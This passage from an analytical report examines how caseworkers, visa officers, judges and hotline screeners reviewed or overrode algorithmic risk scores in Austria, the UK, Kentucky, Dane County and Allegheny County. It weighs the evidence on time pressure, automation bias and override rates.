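A low override rate is also evidence, but weaker than it looks, because it does not show how often the software changed the result. Suppose caseworkers place 95 of every 100 jobseekers in the group the software proposes. If they would have chosen that group for 85 of those jobseekers without seeing a score, the software changed the result for about ten people. If they would have chosen it for only 50, the software changed the result for about 45. The override rate is 5% in both cases. To tell them apart, an agency would need caseworkers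 to record their own assessment of some jobseekers before seeing the score.

The test also requires a significant effect on the person. A 2020 study by the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the Austrian Academy of Sciences had concluded that the score had far-reaching consequences for counselling and for jobseekers. This is easy to accept for someone in the low group who wanted an expensive training course, but less obvious for someone in the high group who was about to start a job anyway.

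### The ruling of September 2025

The case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which annulled the ban again on 1 September 2025. This time the court applied the SCHUFA test. According to PPC Land, it found that the caseworkers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature" and that they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in individual cases.

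The court relied on several features of the system:

- A caseworker always had to interview the jobseeker before assessing the person's chances.
- Training told caseworkers to look for things that AMAS left out, such as motivation, debt, housing and detailed qualifications.
- The software showed the reasons for a classification, and each regional office had an AMAS representative who could check a score that looked wrong.
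- Once a caseworker had corrected a score, the software could not overwrite the correction.
- The AMS would monitor how often caseworkers changed scores and could step in if someone accepted them routinely.
- Each office had an ombudsperson for complaints.

Some of these would probably have helped. Protecting corrections mattered because the model produced new forecasts as a case went on. A caseworker who had moved the woman from group C to group B might otherwise have found her back in C a few months later. Allhutter, Fischer and Mager (2020), in *AMS Algorithm on trial*, had warned that administrative data gave a simplified picture of people's chances and had called for specific training in the use of algorithms.

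The monitoring would have drawn attention to Austrian caseworkers who changed too few scores, whereas in Poland every change risked drawing attention. But a caseworker could have satisfied the monitors without reading more files, for example by changing the scores of people close to a threshold.

The interview requirement guarantees that the caseworker and the jobseeker talk before the caseworker reaches a conclusion, but the caseworker may still see the score before forming a view. Because the guideline made the score the starting point of the discussion, the risk of anchoring remained.

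None of the listed features set a minimum length for a consultation. They gave caseworkers more information, firmer authority and a reason to disagree with the software. But reading the explanation of a score, asking the AMAS representative for a check and explaining a correction to the jobseeker all lengthen appointments, which the AMS wanted to speed up.

PPC Land's short account of the 30-page ruling mentions neither the length of consultations nor the number of overrides, though the court may have dealt with both. In a passage that PPC Land quotes, the court found "no indications" that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. This was a prediction about a system that the AMS had not yet made compulsory, and it rested mainly on the AMS's instructions to its staff.

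The authority had said in 2020 that routine acceptance could not be ruled out, and the court now said that there were no signs of it. Both can be true, so the outcome depended largely on who had to prove what. The EU Court had repeated in SCHUFA that whoever is responsible for processing personal data must be able to show that the processing complies with the GDPR's basic principles. On a strict view, the AMS should therefore have had to produce evidence that its caseworkers really reviewed the scores. On a more lenient view, an agency can only show good rules and controls before a system starts, and it would be unfair to demand results from a system that the authority had stopped.

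The court did not allow an ordinary appeal. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a database entry on the case, notes that the authority could still file an extraordinary appeal. The entry also describes the ruling as support for the continued use of AMAS, although the system was no longer available to use.

### What a deleted pilot can show

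The AMS had been testing AMAS since the end of 2018, so evidence on how caseworkers handled the score may once have existed. In April 2019, the AMS told the ombud that it was constantly comparing its forecasts with what happened to people. At that stage it had categorised jobseekers but had not yet treated anyone differently as a result. If the later pilot recorded overrides, those records were probably among the material the AMS deleted.

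PPC Land reports that the AMS continued a voluntary pilot while it waited for the courts. This conflicts with Kopf's statement that the AMS had to delete everything in 2020, and with PPC Land's own report that the system had been suspended since January 2021. Kopf ran the agency, so his account is more likely to be right.

Even with complete pilot data, the override rate might have been a poor guide to what would happen once every caseworker had to use the score. Caseworkers who volunteer to use a new tool may trust it more than their colleagues do, or they may have lighter caseloads and more time to question it. A count of overrides also would not show the effect of short consultations unless the AMS recorded how long each one lasted. The best test would have been to introduce the score in some offices and not in others, and to vary the length of appointments separately.

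The Austrian case is therefore much stronger evidence about the law than about how caseworkers would behave. A caseworker's signature does not by itself take a score outside Article 22, but an Austrian court has accepted a particular set of safeguards as enough. It is unknown whether caseworkers would have followed those safeguards in a short appointment. The authority may have been right about what they would do, but its ban made this much harder to check.

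Kopf has said that the AMS will not revive AMAS and that anyone building such a system today would probably use AI instead of regression. That could make the caseworker's job harder. The weights in one version of AMAS would fit on a single page, and a caseworker could at least point to the ones that had lowered a jobseeker's score.

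## United Kingdom visas: daily decision targets set by risk colour

The Austrian employment service deleted its score before anyone could see how caseworkers would use it in a short appointment. British visa offices used a score from 2015 until August 2020, and inspectors examined their work while the system was running. The inspectors published how many decisions each caseworker had to make per day and the outcomes for each risk rating, so the British evidence links time, score and decision more closely than the Polish or Austrian evidence does.

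UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that runs the visa system, processed about 2.9 million applications in 2015/16, more than three-quarters of them for visits. Applicants filled in an online form and took their documents to an application centre. The file then went to a decision-making centre, where an entry clearance officer granted or refused the visa. Officers normally did not meet the applicant, so time per case here means time spent on the file.

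### How an application got its colour

Before a caseworker opened the file, software called the streaming tool rated the application green, amber or red. In *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, David Bolt (2017), then chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes a decision tree. After an assistant entered the application, the answers to a series of yes/no questions determined its colour. Green meant low risk, amber meant the evidence was limited or evenly balanced, and red meant the applicant's circumstances made a refusal more likely. Istanbul also had a "super green" rating for people who had travelled to Britain before and were applying in similar circumstances.

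By 2018 the Home Office was using a version of the tool that added up points. Bolt (2020), in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*, lists nationality among the inputs, along with age, occupation, sponsor, reason for travel, travel history and a year's records of immigration abuses by similar groups of applicants. The tool introduced in 2015 already used nationality data, according to *An inspection of visit visa operations* by Bolt's successor, David Neal (2023).

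The Home Office did more checks on amber and red applications, a step it calls enrichment. Staff might verify documents, phone an employer, interview a sponsor in Britain or check whether the applicant had obeyed the rules on earlier trips. The colour therefore affected both the evidence a caseworker had and what they expected to find.

### From daily targets to minutes per case

The centres also set a daily target for each colour. Managers said it was the number of decisions a fully trained caseworker should be able to complete in one shift, and that they had agreed the figures with staff to be stretching but achievable. The minutes in the table assume a seven-hour day spent entirely on decisions. The inspectors don't state the length of the standard day they used, but seven hours fits their own conversion. An eight-hour day would add a seventh to each figure, and breaks and computer failures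 would reduce it.

| Type of application | Croydon: daily target | Minutes each | Istanbul: daily target | Minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, super green | not used | – | 100 | 4.2 |
| Visit, green | 75 | 5.6 | 70 | 6.0 |
| Visit, amber | 35 | 12.0 | 35 | 12.0 |
| Visit, red | 25 | 16.8 | 30 | 14.0 |
| Settlement, for example to join a spouse | 12 | 35.0 | 12 | 35.0 |

It makes sense to spend more time on applications that are more likely to cause trouble. At Croydon's target speeds, red files would have taken nearly half of the working time for the applications it decided in early 2017, although they were 27% of the total. Green files, which were 57% of the total, would have taken a third of the time.

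The colour also limited how long a caseworker had to discover that it was wrong. In Lijo's model, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a Croydon caseworker who spent all the available time looking would find about 97% of the errors in red files and 67% in green ones. A risky applicant wrongly rated green would be in the group that got less time.

Caseworkers in Istanbul often exceeded their daily targets. They averaged 92 visit visa decisions a day in June 2016, 90 in July, 92 in August, 72 in September and 117 in October. Bolt also reports an average of 137 for October and November, but his summary gives that figure for November alone. He said this rate allowed just over three minutes per decision, which left even an experienced caseworker little time to consider the evidence carefully.

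An easy mix of applications can't explain an average of 137 decisions a day, because the target was 100 even when every case was super-green. Senior managers said they had borrowed caseworkers from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked slightly longer days. If the average left out the borrowed caseworkers' days, it would overstate the pace. But the true working time would have to be 37% more than the recorded time to bring the average down even to 100.

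The tool did not create this hurry, since caseworkers in Istanbul were already averaging 90 or more decisions a day in June and July 2016, before the office adopted it at the beginning of August. Croydon, which had used the colours since early 2015, was slower throughout, with monthly averages between 34 and 76 decisions a day. Bolt could not say whether the targets themselves were appropriate.

### Half of the red applications succeeded

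Croydon's outcomes for visit visas in January and February 2017 show large differences between the colours.

| Colour | Share refused | Share granted | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.64% | 96.36% | 13,560 |
| Amber | 18.92% | 81.08% | 3,662 |
| Red | 51.41% | 48.59% | 6,421 |

British caseworkers clearly did not treat red as an order to refuse. In two months they granted about 3,120 red applications, each of which first needed a manager's approval, and refused about 490 green ones. These make up 18% of all green and red decisions, whereas Polish caseworkers changed 0.58% of profiles.

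However, a colour was a weaker recommendation than a Polish profile. Red partly meant that the caseworker should examine the application more closely, so a caseworker who did that and then granted the visa was using the tool as intended. The 18% is therefore only roughly comparable to an override rate.

These figures also do not show that caseworkers reviewed the applications carefully. A grant rate of about half does not show whether the right applicants got visas. The red results are also weak evidence about green applications, which got a third of the time and fewer checks. If no refusals were wrongful, the green refusal rate of 3.64% could mean that 4% of green applicants did not qualify and caseworkers caught 91% of them, or that 10% did not qualify and caseworkers caught about 36%.

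At Croydon, someone once temporarily deleted a question from the tool, and some applications that would normally have been rated green were rated amber. Staff remembered the episode because it gave them extra work. Croydon could have checked whether caseworkers refused these applicants more often than similar applicants rated green. If they did, either the colour or the additional checking must have caused the difference. The inspection report mentions no such comparison.

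### Case notes that would fit anyone

The inspectors also read the files for 40 visit visas that Croydon had granted and found incomplete or generic case notes in 25. Caseworkers had written thirteen notes from nearly the same template, stating that they had viewed the form and considered the applicant's circumstances, without mentioning any of those circumstances. The template also included the words "Streamed Green. Risk assessment – Low."

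One such note concerned an amber application from a man who wanted to spend three months with his British wife. She was going to pay for everything and had just over £400 in the bank. According to the note, staff had completed a second level of extra checks, but the Home Office admitted that nobody had carried them out.

Inspectors found no generic notes among the 40 granted visit visas they sampled in Istanbul, even though caseworkers there were making between one and a half and three times as many visit decisions a day as Croydon's when the two centres processed these applications. The daily target therefore seems unlikely to explain Croydon's generic notes by itself. Croydon staff said they had been trained to tailor each note but instructed locally to copy and paste. The Home Office at first replied that a low-risk grant needed only a confirmation that the caseworker was satisfied, and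 later said that no local guidance existed. If the staff were right, the template was mainly a management decision, though it suited a centre with high targets. The template also shows a weakness of any rule that officials must write down reasons, since a pasted sentence reads the same whether or not it is true.

Missing documents are more clearly linked to time. The guidance required caseworkers to keep copies of relevant documents when they refused an application or granted an amber or red one. Forty-seven Croydon files and 14 Istanbul files that should have contained copies had none. Croydon managers pointed out that their caseworkers did their own photocopying and that the targets did not allow time for it, while Istanbul had local staff to help.

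The inspectors could not confirm from the documents on file that 81 of 409 decisions, about one in five, were reasonable. This is not an error rate, because a caseworker may have made a sound decision and thrown away the evidence. The sample was also unrepresentative, because the inspectors asked for equal numbers of grants and refusals in the first 320 files, and the later files were all refusals.

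The breakdown gives little evidence that time alone determined the quality of decisions. Inspectors had this difficulty with 19% of settlement decisions, for which caseworkers had about 35 minutes, and with 20% of visit decisions. The rate was also 20% at each centre, although Istanbul worked much faster. But settlement cases are harder, and this measure depends on what caseworkers kept on file as well as how well they reasoned.

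Disagreement with the decision itself is a stronger test. The inspectors disputed 30 decisions, 27 of them refusals. The Home Office revoked seven of the refusals, agreed to reassess another seven, accepted that two decisions were of poor quality and stood by the remaining 14.

In one of these cases, a delivery driver living in Israel had applied to visit Britain for five days with his wife and son. His employer, a large soft drinks company, was paying for a trip for 700 employees and family members. Staff had taken the time to contact the company, which confirmed everything he had said. The caseworker still refused the visa, partly on the grounds that nothing showed that the driver earned what he claimed or that the company could afford the trip. By the time the Home Office reversed the decision, the group had travelled without him. The company then withdrew its offer to pay, and the Home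 Office refused him again.

### Managers reviewed only the departures

A manager had to review any decision to grant a red application or refuse a green one. Decisions that agreed with the colour needed no such review, so about 13,000 green grants at Croydon in those two months could be issued without one. Croydon had five managers instead of the eight it was supposed to have, and they had to review about 3,600 decisions that went against the colour. Each manager had about 18 of these per working day, on top of other mandatory reviews, such as those of suspected deception. Croydon's managers said they had been unable to do any random sampling.

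Managers who review only the cases where the caseworker and the software disagree will miss the mistakes that both made. The arrangement also gave caseworkers a reason to agree with the risk colour, since agreement closed the case. Staff at Croydon also had another reason to hurry. Several said the only feedback they got was criticism for making too few decisions, and one described an email from a manager demanding more without any advice on how to achieve it.

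Bolt was concerned about confirmation bias, which he defined as an unconscious reluctance to look for evidence against the rating or to give such evidence proper weight. He thought demanding targets might worsen this bias, which is close to automation bias. A caseworker with five or six minutes for a green file may well stop at the first document that fits the rating. He warned that the tool could in effect decide applications, especially green ones.

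The inspection contains some direct evidence for this. Caseworkers and managers said that the colour was usually right but only a guide. Yet when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the colour to justify them. This shows how managers defended the decisions, which may differ from how caseworkers reached them.

The Home Office rejected the recommendation on confirmation bias. It replied that caseworkers had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules, whatever its colour. It added that a new review system, introduced in April 2017 after the inspection, included a daily random check that would cover green grants. In December 2017, responding to press reports of whistleblowers' complaints, the Home Office (2017) said there was no evidence that its operational standards affected the quality of decisions.

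The reply about the Immigration Rules describes what caseworkers were supposed to do, which nobody had disputed. The random check was a better answer because it addressed the gap Bolt had found. The statement about evidence is hard to assess because the Home Office did not say whether it had ever compared decisions made under different targets. The checks also depended on having enough managers. An internal exercise at Croydon found that in the summer of 2018 eight senior staff could give only light-touch reviews to the decisions of 45 caseworkers.

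### More minutes and fewer green refusals

By Bolt's second inspection, which ran from September 2018 to August 2019, Croydon had lower targets for visit visas. Caseworkers had to decide 54 green, 27 amber or 22.5 red applications a day, which gave them about 7.8, 15.6 and 18.7 minutes per application. Managers reported that, for visitors from Africa, caseworkers were granting 99.5% of green applications and 55% of red ones.

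So caseworkers now had about two more minutes for each green application than in early 2017, but they were refusing 0.5% of them instead of 3.64%. The comparison is rough, because the later figures cover only African applicants and the Home Office had changed the tool. A more accurate tool would leave fewer green applications to refuse. Still, these figures do not show that the extra time led caseworkers to disagree with green ratings more often. Bolt was satisfied that caseworkers did not refuse red applications automatically, but he was less sure that they assessed every green one on its merits.

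The internal review rules may have discouraged caseworkers from questioning a green rating. According to the rules, the number of green refusals "should be minimal" if staff used and refined the tool properly. By that reasoning, frequent agreement with green ratings was a sign that the tool was working, but hurried caseworkers would also have agreed often.

Managers seldom changed the decisions they reviewed. In Croydon, they overturned 2.0% in 2016 and 2.1% in the first ten months of 2018. The rate was 11% in 2017, but Warsaw's rose to 61% that year, so a change in record-keeping may explain both figures. Because the mandatory reviews concentrated on decisions that departed from the risk colour, the low rates suggest that managers rarely made caseworkers follow the colour.

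Staff at all four centres that Bolt visited also felt that the workload made managers reluctant to let them postpone a decision for further checks, so they had to decide on what was already in the file. More minutes per case would not help a caseworker who had to wait until the next day for an employer's reply. Some staff also complained that the Home Office relied too much on the tool to identify risks and that their own role was being "dumbed down".

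### The challenge that ended the colours

In June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a technology campaign group, brought a legal challenge. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account from the charity's barristers, reports that the charity argued that using nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 and that the tool encouraged confirmation bias.

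It also argued that the tool created a feedback loop. Applicants of a listed nationality got a higher risk score, officials then refused more of them, and the Home Office used the high refusal rate to justify keeping that nationality on the list. Short review times could strengthen this loop, because a hurried refusal would count as evidence of risk as much as a careful one.

The two sides disagreed about how much nationality mattered. Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* says that applicants of the listed nationalities automatically got a red rating. Earlier in 2020, the Home Office had said that the list was one of several criteria it applied together, and that a minister had lawfully authorised extra scrutiny of those nationalities. It declined to publish more about the method, saying applicants might use the details to manipulate the system.

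The Home Office suspended the tool from 7 August 2020 while it redesigned the process. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that it did so without a court decision, so no judge ruled on the discrimination claim or on confirmation bias. The barristers' summary does not mention the daily targets. Removing nationality from the tool would have made the rating fairer in one respect, but it would not have given caseworkers more time to check it.

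### From colours to "complex" and "non-complex"

The Home Office first replaced the tool with four questions that clerks answered by hand:

- Had the applicant travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in the Schengen area or European Economic Area, in the last five years?
- Would the trip cost the applicant no more than 10% of their annual income?
- Had the applicant or a financial sponsor been in work for the past two years?
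- Would the stay last less than a month?

An applicant who met at least three conditions was "non-complex", and the file went to an administrative officer. Anyone else was "complex", and the file went to an executive officer, one grade higher. In October 2021 the Home Office reintroduced a list of nationalities that could face closer examination. The next month it partly automated the process and named it the Complexity Application Routing Solution, or CARS.

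When Neal inspected CARS between December 2022 and January 2023, it contained 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to the complex queue. Each profile combined nationality with other characteristics, but some were broad. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular place, on the grounds that about 6% of such visitors had later claimed asylum.

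Administrative officers had a target of 40 to 50 decisions a day and executive officers a target of 25. On a seven-hour day, that is 8.4 to 10.5 minutes for a non-complex application and 16.8 minutes for a complex one. A complex application was allowed the same time as a red one at Croydon in 2017, and a non-complex one at least 50% more time than a green one. Caseworkers told the inspectors that they felt under pressure to meet the targets, and that they could meet them on days with many family or group applications but sometimes missed them on other days.

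The clerks who entered the applications were also under time pressure. Those in Croydon had to process 70 a day, or one every 6 minutes, and those in Liverpool 50 a day, or one every 8.4 minutes. "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words," one said. Clerks still typed in details such as income, sometimes converting it from another currency first, and caseworkers complained that mistakes at this stage sent files to the wrong queue. The inspectors found that 96 of 100 sampled applications had gone to the correct queue, but this mainly shows that CARS followed its own criteria.

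The target also gave administrative officers a reason to grant. They said that they either issued the visa or passed the file to an executive officer as complex, and that files they passed on did not count towards their target. Caseworkers passed on 15% of the visit applications that the Home Office received worldwide on 1 November 2022 and first classed as non-complex. At that rate, an officer with a target of 45 would have to open about 53 files to get credit for 45, which reduces the time for each from 9.3 minutes to 8. Officers still passed cases on, but they might have passed on more if those files had counted.

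Neal's inspectors looked for confirmation bias and found little. In 81 of the 100 files, they saw no evidence that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the caseworker had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it was needed to show that the right grade had handled the case. Several caseworkers said they never looked at the routing result, and inspectors who watched them work saw nothing to contradict this. But administrative officers can tell the result without looking, because they normally receive only files that CARS has classed as non-complex.

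The rules on review had improved since 2017. Reviewers now had to check 10% of both complex and non-complex decisions every day, including decisions that agreed with the routing. But they did fewer checks when many new caseworkers arrived, which is when mistakes are probably most likely. Of the 100 sampled applications, 16 had been reviewed, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews. Managers said quality mattered more than quantity, but caseworkers said their monthly conversations with managers were about quantity.

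Neal's verdict was favourable overall, and he found that caseworkers generally decided applications on their individual merits and considered the evidence soundly. The routing also helped direct checks to the right files, and in one week Croydon's checking team found 80 to 100 forgeries among the applications CARS sent it. He mainly criticised the weak checks on routing and decisions. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines Home Office Visas* reports that the Home Office accepted all five of his recommendations, which included better checks but did not propose changing the targets.

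The Home Office still routes applications by complexity. For visit visas it uses a semi-automated version called CARS(V), under rules in its *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023) that took effect on 25 April 2023. In April 2025 it issued similar guidance for marriage and family visas and for refugees' family reunion applications. The version for student visas is fully automated, according to the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution* (2025), because the software can read every answer it needs from the application. Clerks do not have to look for trigger words, and none sees the form at that stage.

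## United States bail and child welfare: officials who departed from the score

American bail courts show more clearly than the British system when officials disagree with the software, because the score often comes with a recommendation for a particular decision. A red rating meant that a British caseworker should look harder, so granting a red application did not quite contradict the software. Kentucky judges made bail decisions in a few minutes, yet they rejected about half of the recommendations they received in the two years after a new law in 2011. By comparison, Polish caseworkers changed 0.58% of profiles, with about five minutes for each.

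### A few minutes on the telephone

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial and on what terms. The judge may set money bail, which the defendant must pay to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man couldn't pay and spent the next 83 days in jail.

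*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how judges in Kentucky received the risk score between March 2011 and June 2013. A pretrial officer, who was a court employee, interviewed the defendant, answered twelve yes-or-no questions and added up the points. The officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. In eight sample calls that Albright listened to in 2019, the officer gave the defendant's name, age, charges and risk information and quoted from the police report. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. Albright could not observe the calls behind her data, so her description of them as taking "a few minutes" is not a measurement.

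The judge heard only whether the risk was low (0–5 points), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). Suppose a man faces a serious felony charge (1 point), has another case pending (7), has missed a court date before (2) and has a misdemeanour conviction (2). His 12 points make him a moderate risk. He gets 2 more if the officer can't verify that he has lived in the area for the past year, which required reaching at least five people through his mobile phone. If too few answer, he has 14 points and the judge hears "high". The judge could learn about the unanswered calls by asking, but would need a reason to ask.

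### A recommendation that judges often rejected

Until June 2011, officers did not have to tell judges the risk level. A law that took effect that month required judges to consider it and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough.

Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases, in which the law advised against money bail, with high-risk cases, for which it made no recommendation. Before the law, judges had waived money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised this rate by about 15 percentage points, while the rate for high-risk cases hardly changed. Judges still set money bail in roughly 54% of the low- and moderate-risk cases.

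That override rate depends heavily on where the legislature set the cut-off. A recommendation to release only people with fewer than 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing, and the same judges on the same calls might have overridden it far less often.

A quick rejection of the score also doesn't prove that the judge examined the case. A judge who has always required money bail for a certain charge can do so again in thirty seconds. In a short call, judges tend to do what is easiest, which for many in Kentucky was probably to follow their old practice. Unlike in Poland, where the ministry could inspect every change, nobody in Kentucky oversaw how judges used the scores, according to The Intercept (2020), and there was no penalty for ignoring them.

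### Sharing the blame

Longer calls probably do not explain the change in 2011, since the law altered what officers and judges had to discuss without setting aside more time for it. New information explains only part of it, because Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, she finds that the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30–40% more likely for defendants just below the cut-off. Release without money bail also rose, from 66% to about 80%, for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no points, even though any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

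Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is public. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether that person would have caused any trouble. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

P(misconduct if released) × blame > P(detention under money bail) × cost of detention.

For example, suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and money bail would keep him in jail half the time. If the judge counts the blame for misconduct as 10 and detention as 3, release has an expected downside of 2 and money bail 1.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature then recommends release and takes enough of the blame to reduce the judge's share to 7, the expected downside of release falls to 1.4. The judge now releases the defendant, despite having learned nothing new about him.

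The results fit this account but don't prove it, since some judges may have followed the recommendation simply because the legislature had made its wishes clear. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* gives another reason to take blame seriously as an explanation. Judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon after. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the score more closely did little for public safety.

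### Overrides that widened a racial gap

The Intercept reports that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson, who has studied Kentucky's reform, told the outlet that judges had read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier paper by Albright that traces the gap between Black and white defendants to two sources. Judges overrode the recommendations for defendants with low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white, and judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. If judges in mostly white counties follow a lenient recommendation and judges elsewhere ignore it, the statewide gap widens even when each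 judge treats Black and white defendants alike, so an audit of individual judges would not detect the problem.

Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who used Kentucky as a case study, stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. The Intercept reports that more than half of the initial benefit there had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Kentucky replaced its score with a different one in July 2013, so the decline spans two tools and may not be entirely due to judges returning to old habits.

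Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight American jurisdictions and found that pretrial officers can also override the assessment, before a judge hears anything. A count of judges' overrides would leave these out, just as the Polish figures left out caseworkers who steered the questionnaire.

### Dane County hid the score in half its hearings

Kentucky's figures don't show whether judges were right to disagree with the recommendations. Dane County, Wisconsin, tested this in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first field experiment of its kind. The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age, the current charge and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns these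 ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment.

A judicial officer called a commissioner makes the decision at a first hearing. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers for both sides could see the score and the recommendation, while in the other half nobody at the hearing could (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The percentages in the last three rows are calculated from their counts.

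| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Signature bond where the formula recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Commissioners who could not see the recommendation still agreed with it about 70% of the time. Showing the recommendation produced a net shift toward it in only about 6 decisions in 100. The Austrian employment service would have needed this kind of comparison to show how much its score influenced caseworkers.

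PBS Wisconsin describes the kind of decision that a score might sway. Commissioner Brian Asmus called the case of Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had once missed a court date, a "close call". Asmus followed the recommendation for a signature bond. The decision looked right two months later, when Armstrong came to court with his family and no new crimes on his record, but a little over two months after that he broke his promise.

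Measuring accuracy across all the cases was harder still, because if a commissioner demands cash, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment still lets the researchers estimate the difference in errors between the two halves of the trial. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would have behaved well on a signature bond. The researchers don't know this number, but it should be about the same in both halves. If commissioners give signature bonds to 55 of the 70 in one half and 53 in the other, they needlessly demand cash from 15 and 17 people respectively. The difference is 2, and it would still be 2 if the unknown number were 80.

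Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the formula's recommendation did not make commissioners' decisions more accurate. Always following it would have made commissioners worse at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, partly because the formula recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. The commissioners' overrides therefore improved on the recommendations overall. But this measure counts a needless demand for cash and a mistaken release as equally bad, and a county that feared violent crime much more than needless detention might reach a different conclusion.

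Overriding a better algorithm could do harm. Albright cites a study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, which found that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. That study tested a different algorithm, so it does not contradict the Dane County result. If its estimate is right, judges who overrode that algorithm as freely as Kentucky's judges overrode theirs would lose much of that benefit.

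In Dane County's final results, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it was not, a difference that could easily be chance. The score did influence decisions. Defendants rated 5 out of 6 for new-crime risk got signature bonds in 45% of cases when commissioners could see the score and 58% when they couldn't. But the score did not change missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues suspect that it was poor at distinguishing risky defendants from safe ones and that bail had little deterrent effect. They estimate that about 95% of defendants would have behaved the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If so, even a perfect review of the score could have prevented few crimes, though it could have spared some people cash bail.

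The trial varied whether commissioners saw the score but not how long they had, so it can't show whether longer hearings would have led to more or better overrides. Unlike Kentucky's judges, the commissioners could also get information from lawyers for both sides, who took part in the hearing.

Dane County kept using the score. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, county official Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would supply it for every eligible defendant in custody. This was four years before the county heard the final results. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow. In 2026, WisPolitics carried an announcement that the county had joined a planning project to examine decisions from first police contact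 to the end of a case. The project may lead to a research partnership with the University of Notre Dame.

### A hotline in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), the county's child maltreatment hotline records 15,000 calls a year. A call screener decides whether each one needs an investigation, in which a social worker visits the family.

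The tool was meant to help when a call left the danger unclear. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child outside the home, and a second estimated the chance of a further call about the child. Both used county records of earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the caseworker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in", but the caseworker could still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approved.

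De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which the caseworker could decide whether to investigate. Caseworkers investigated about 45% both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county lacked the resources for more, but they chose different families. Before the tool was in use, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have flagged as mandatory, and afterward they investigated 71%. But they investigated only 66% of the cases that carried the flag on screen, overriding about a third of the flags even though each override needed a supervisor's agreement.

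### When the software lost part of the record

Some of those flags were wrong. A technical fault sometimes made the database return a zero for a family that had a record, so the score could leave out earlier contacts with child welfare services. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct. The researchers later recalculated the scores that should have appeared, so they could see what caseworkers did when the displayed score was wrong.

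Caseworkers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. After visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores and for 15% of the others. The caseworkers had apparently noticed real signs of need, although the case-opening figures cover only the families they chose to investigate.

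Caseworkers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They still investigated 57% of families with a mistaken mandatory flag, compared with 66% of all flagged families. The need for a supervisor's approval can't fully explain this, because caseworkers discounted inflated scores most clearly in the highest band, where many overrides needed approval. Fear of missing a child in danger may be a better explanation, since a missed case can end in a death, while a needless investigation burdens the family and the county.

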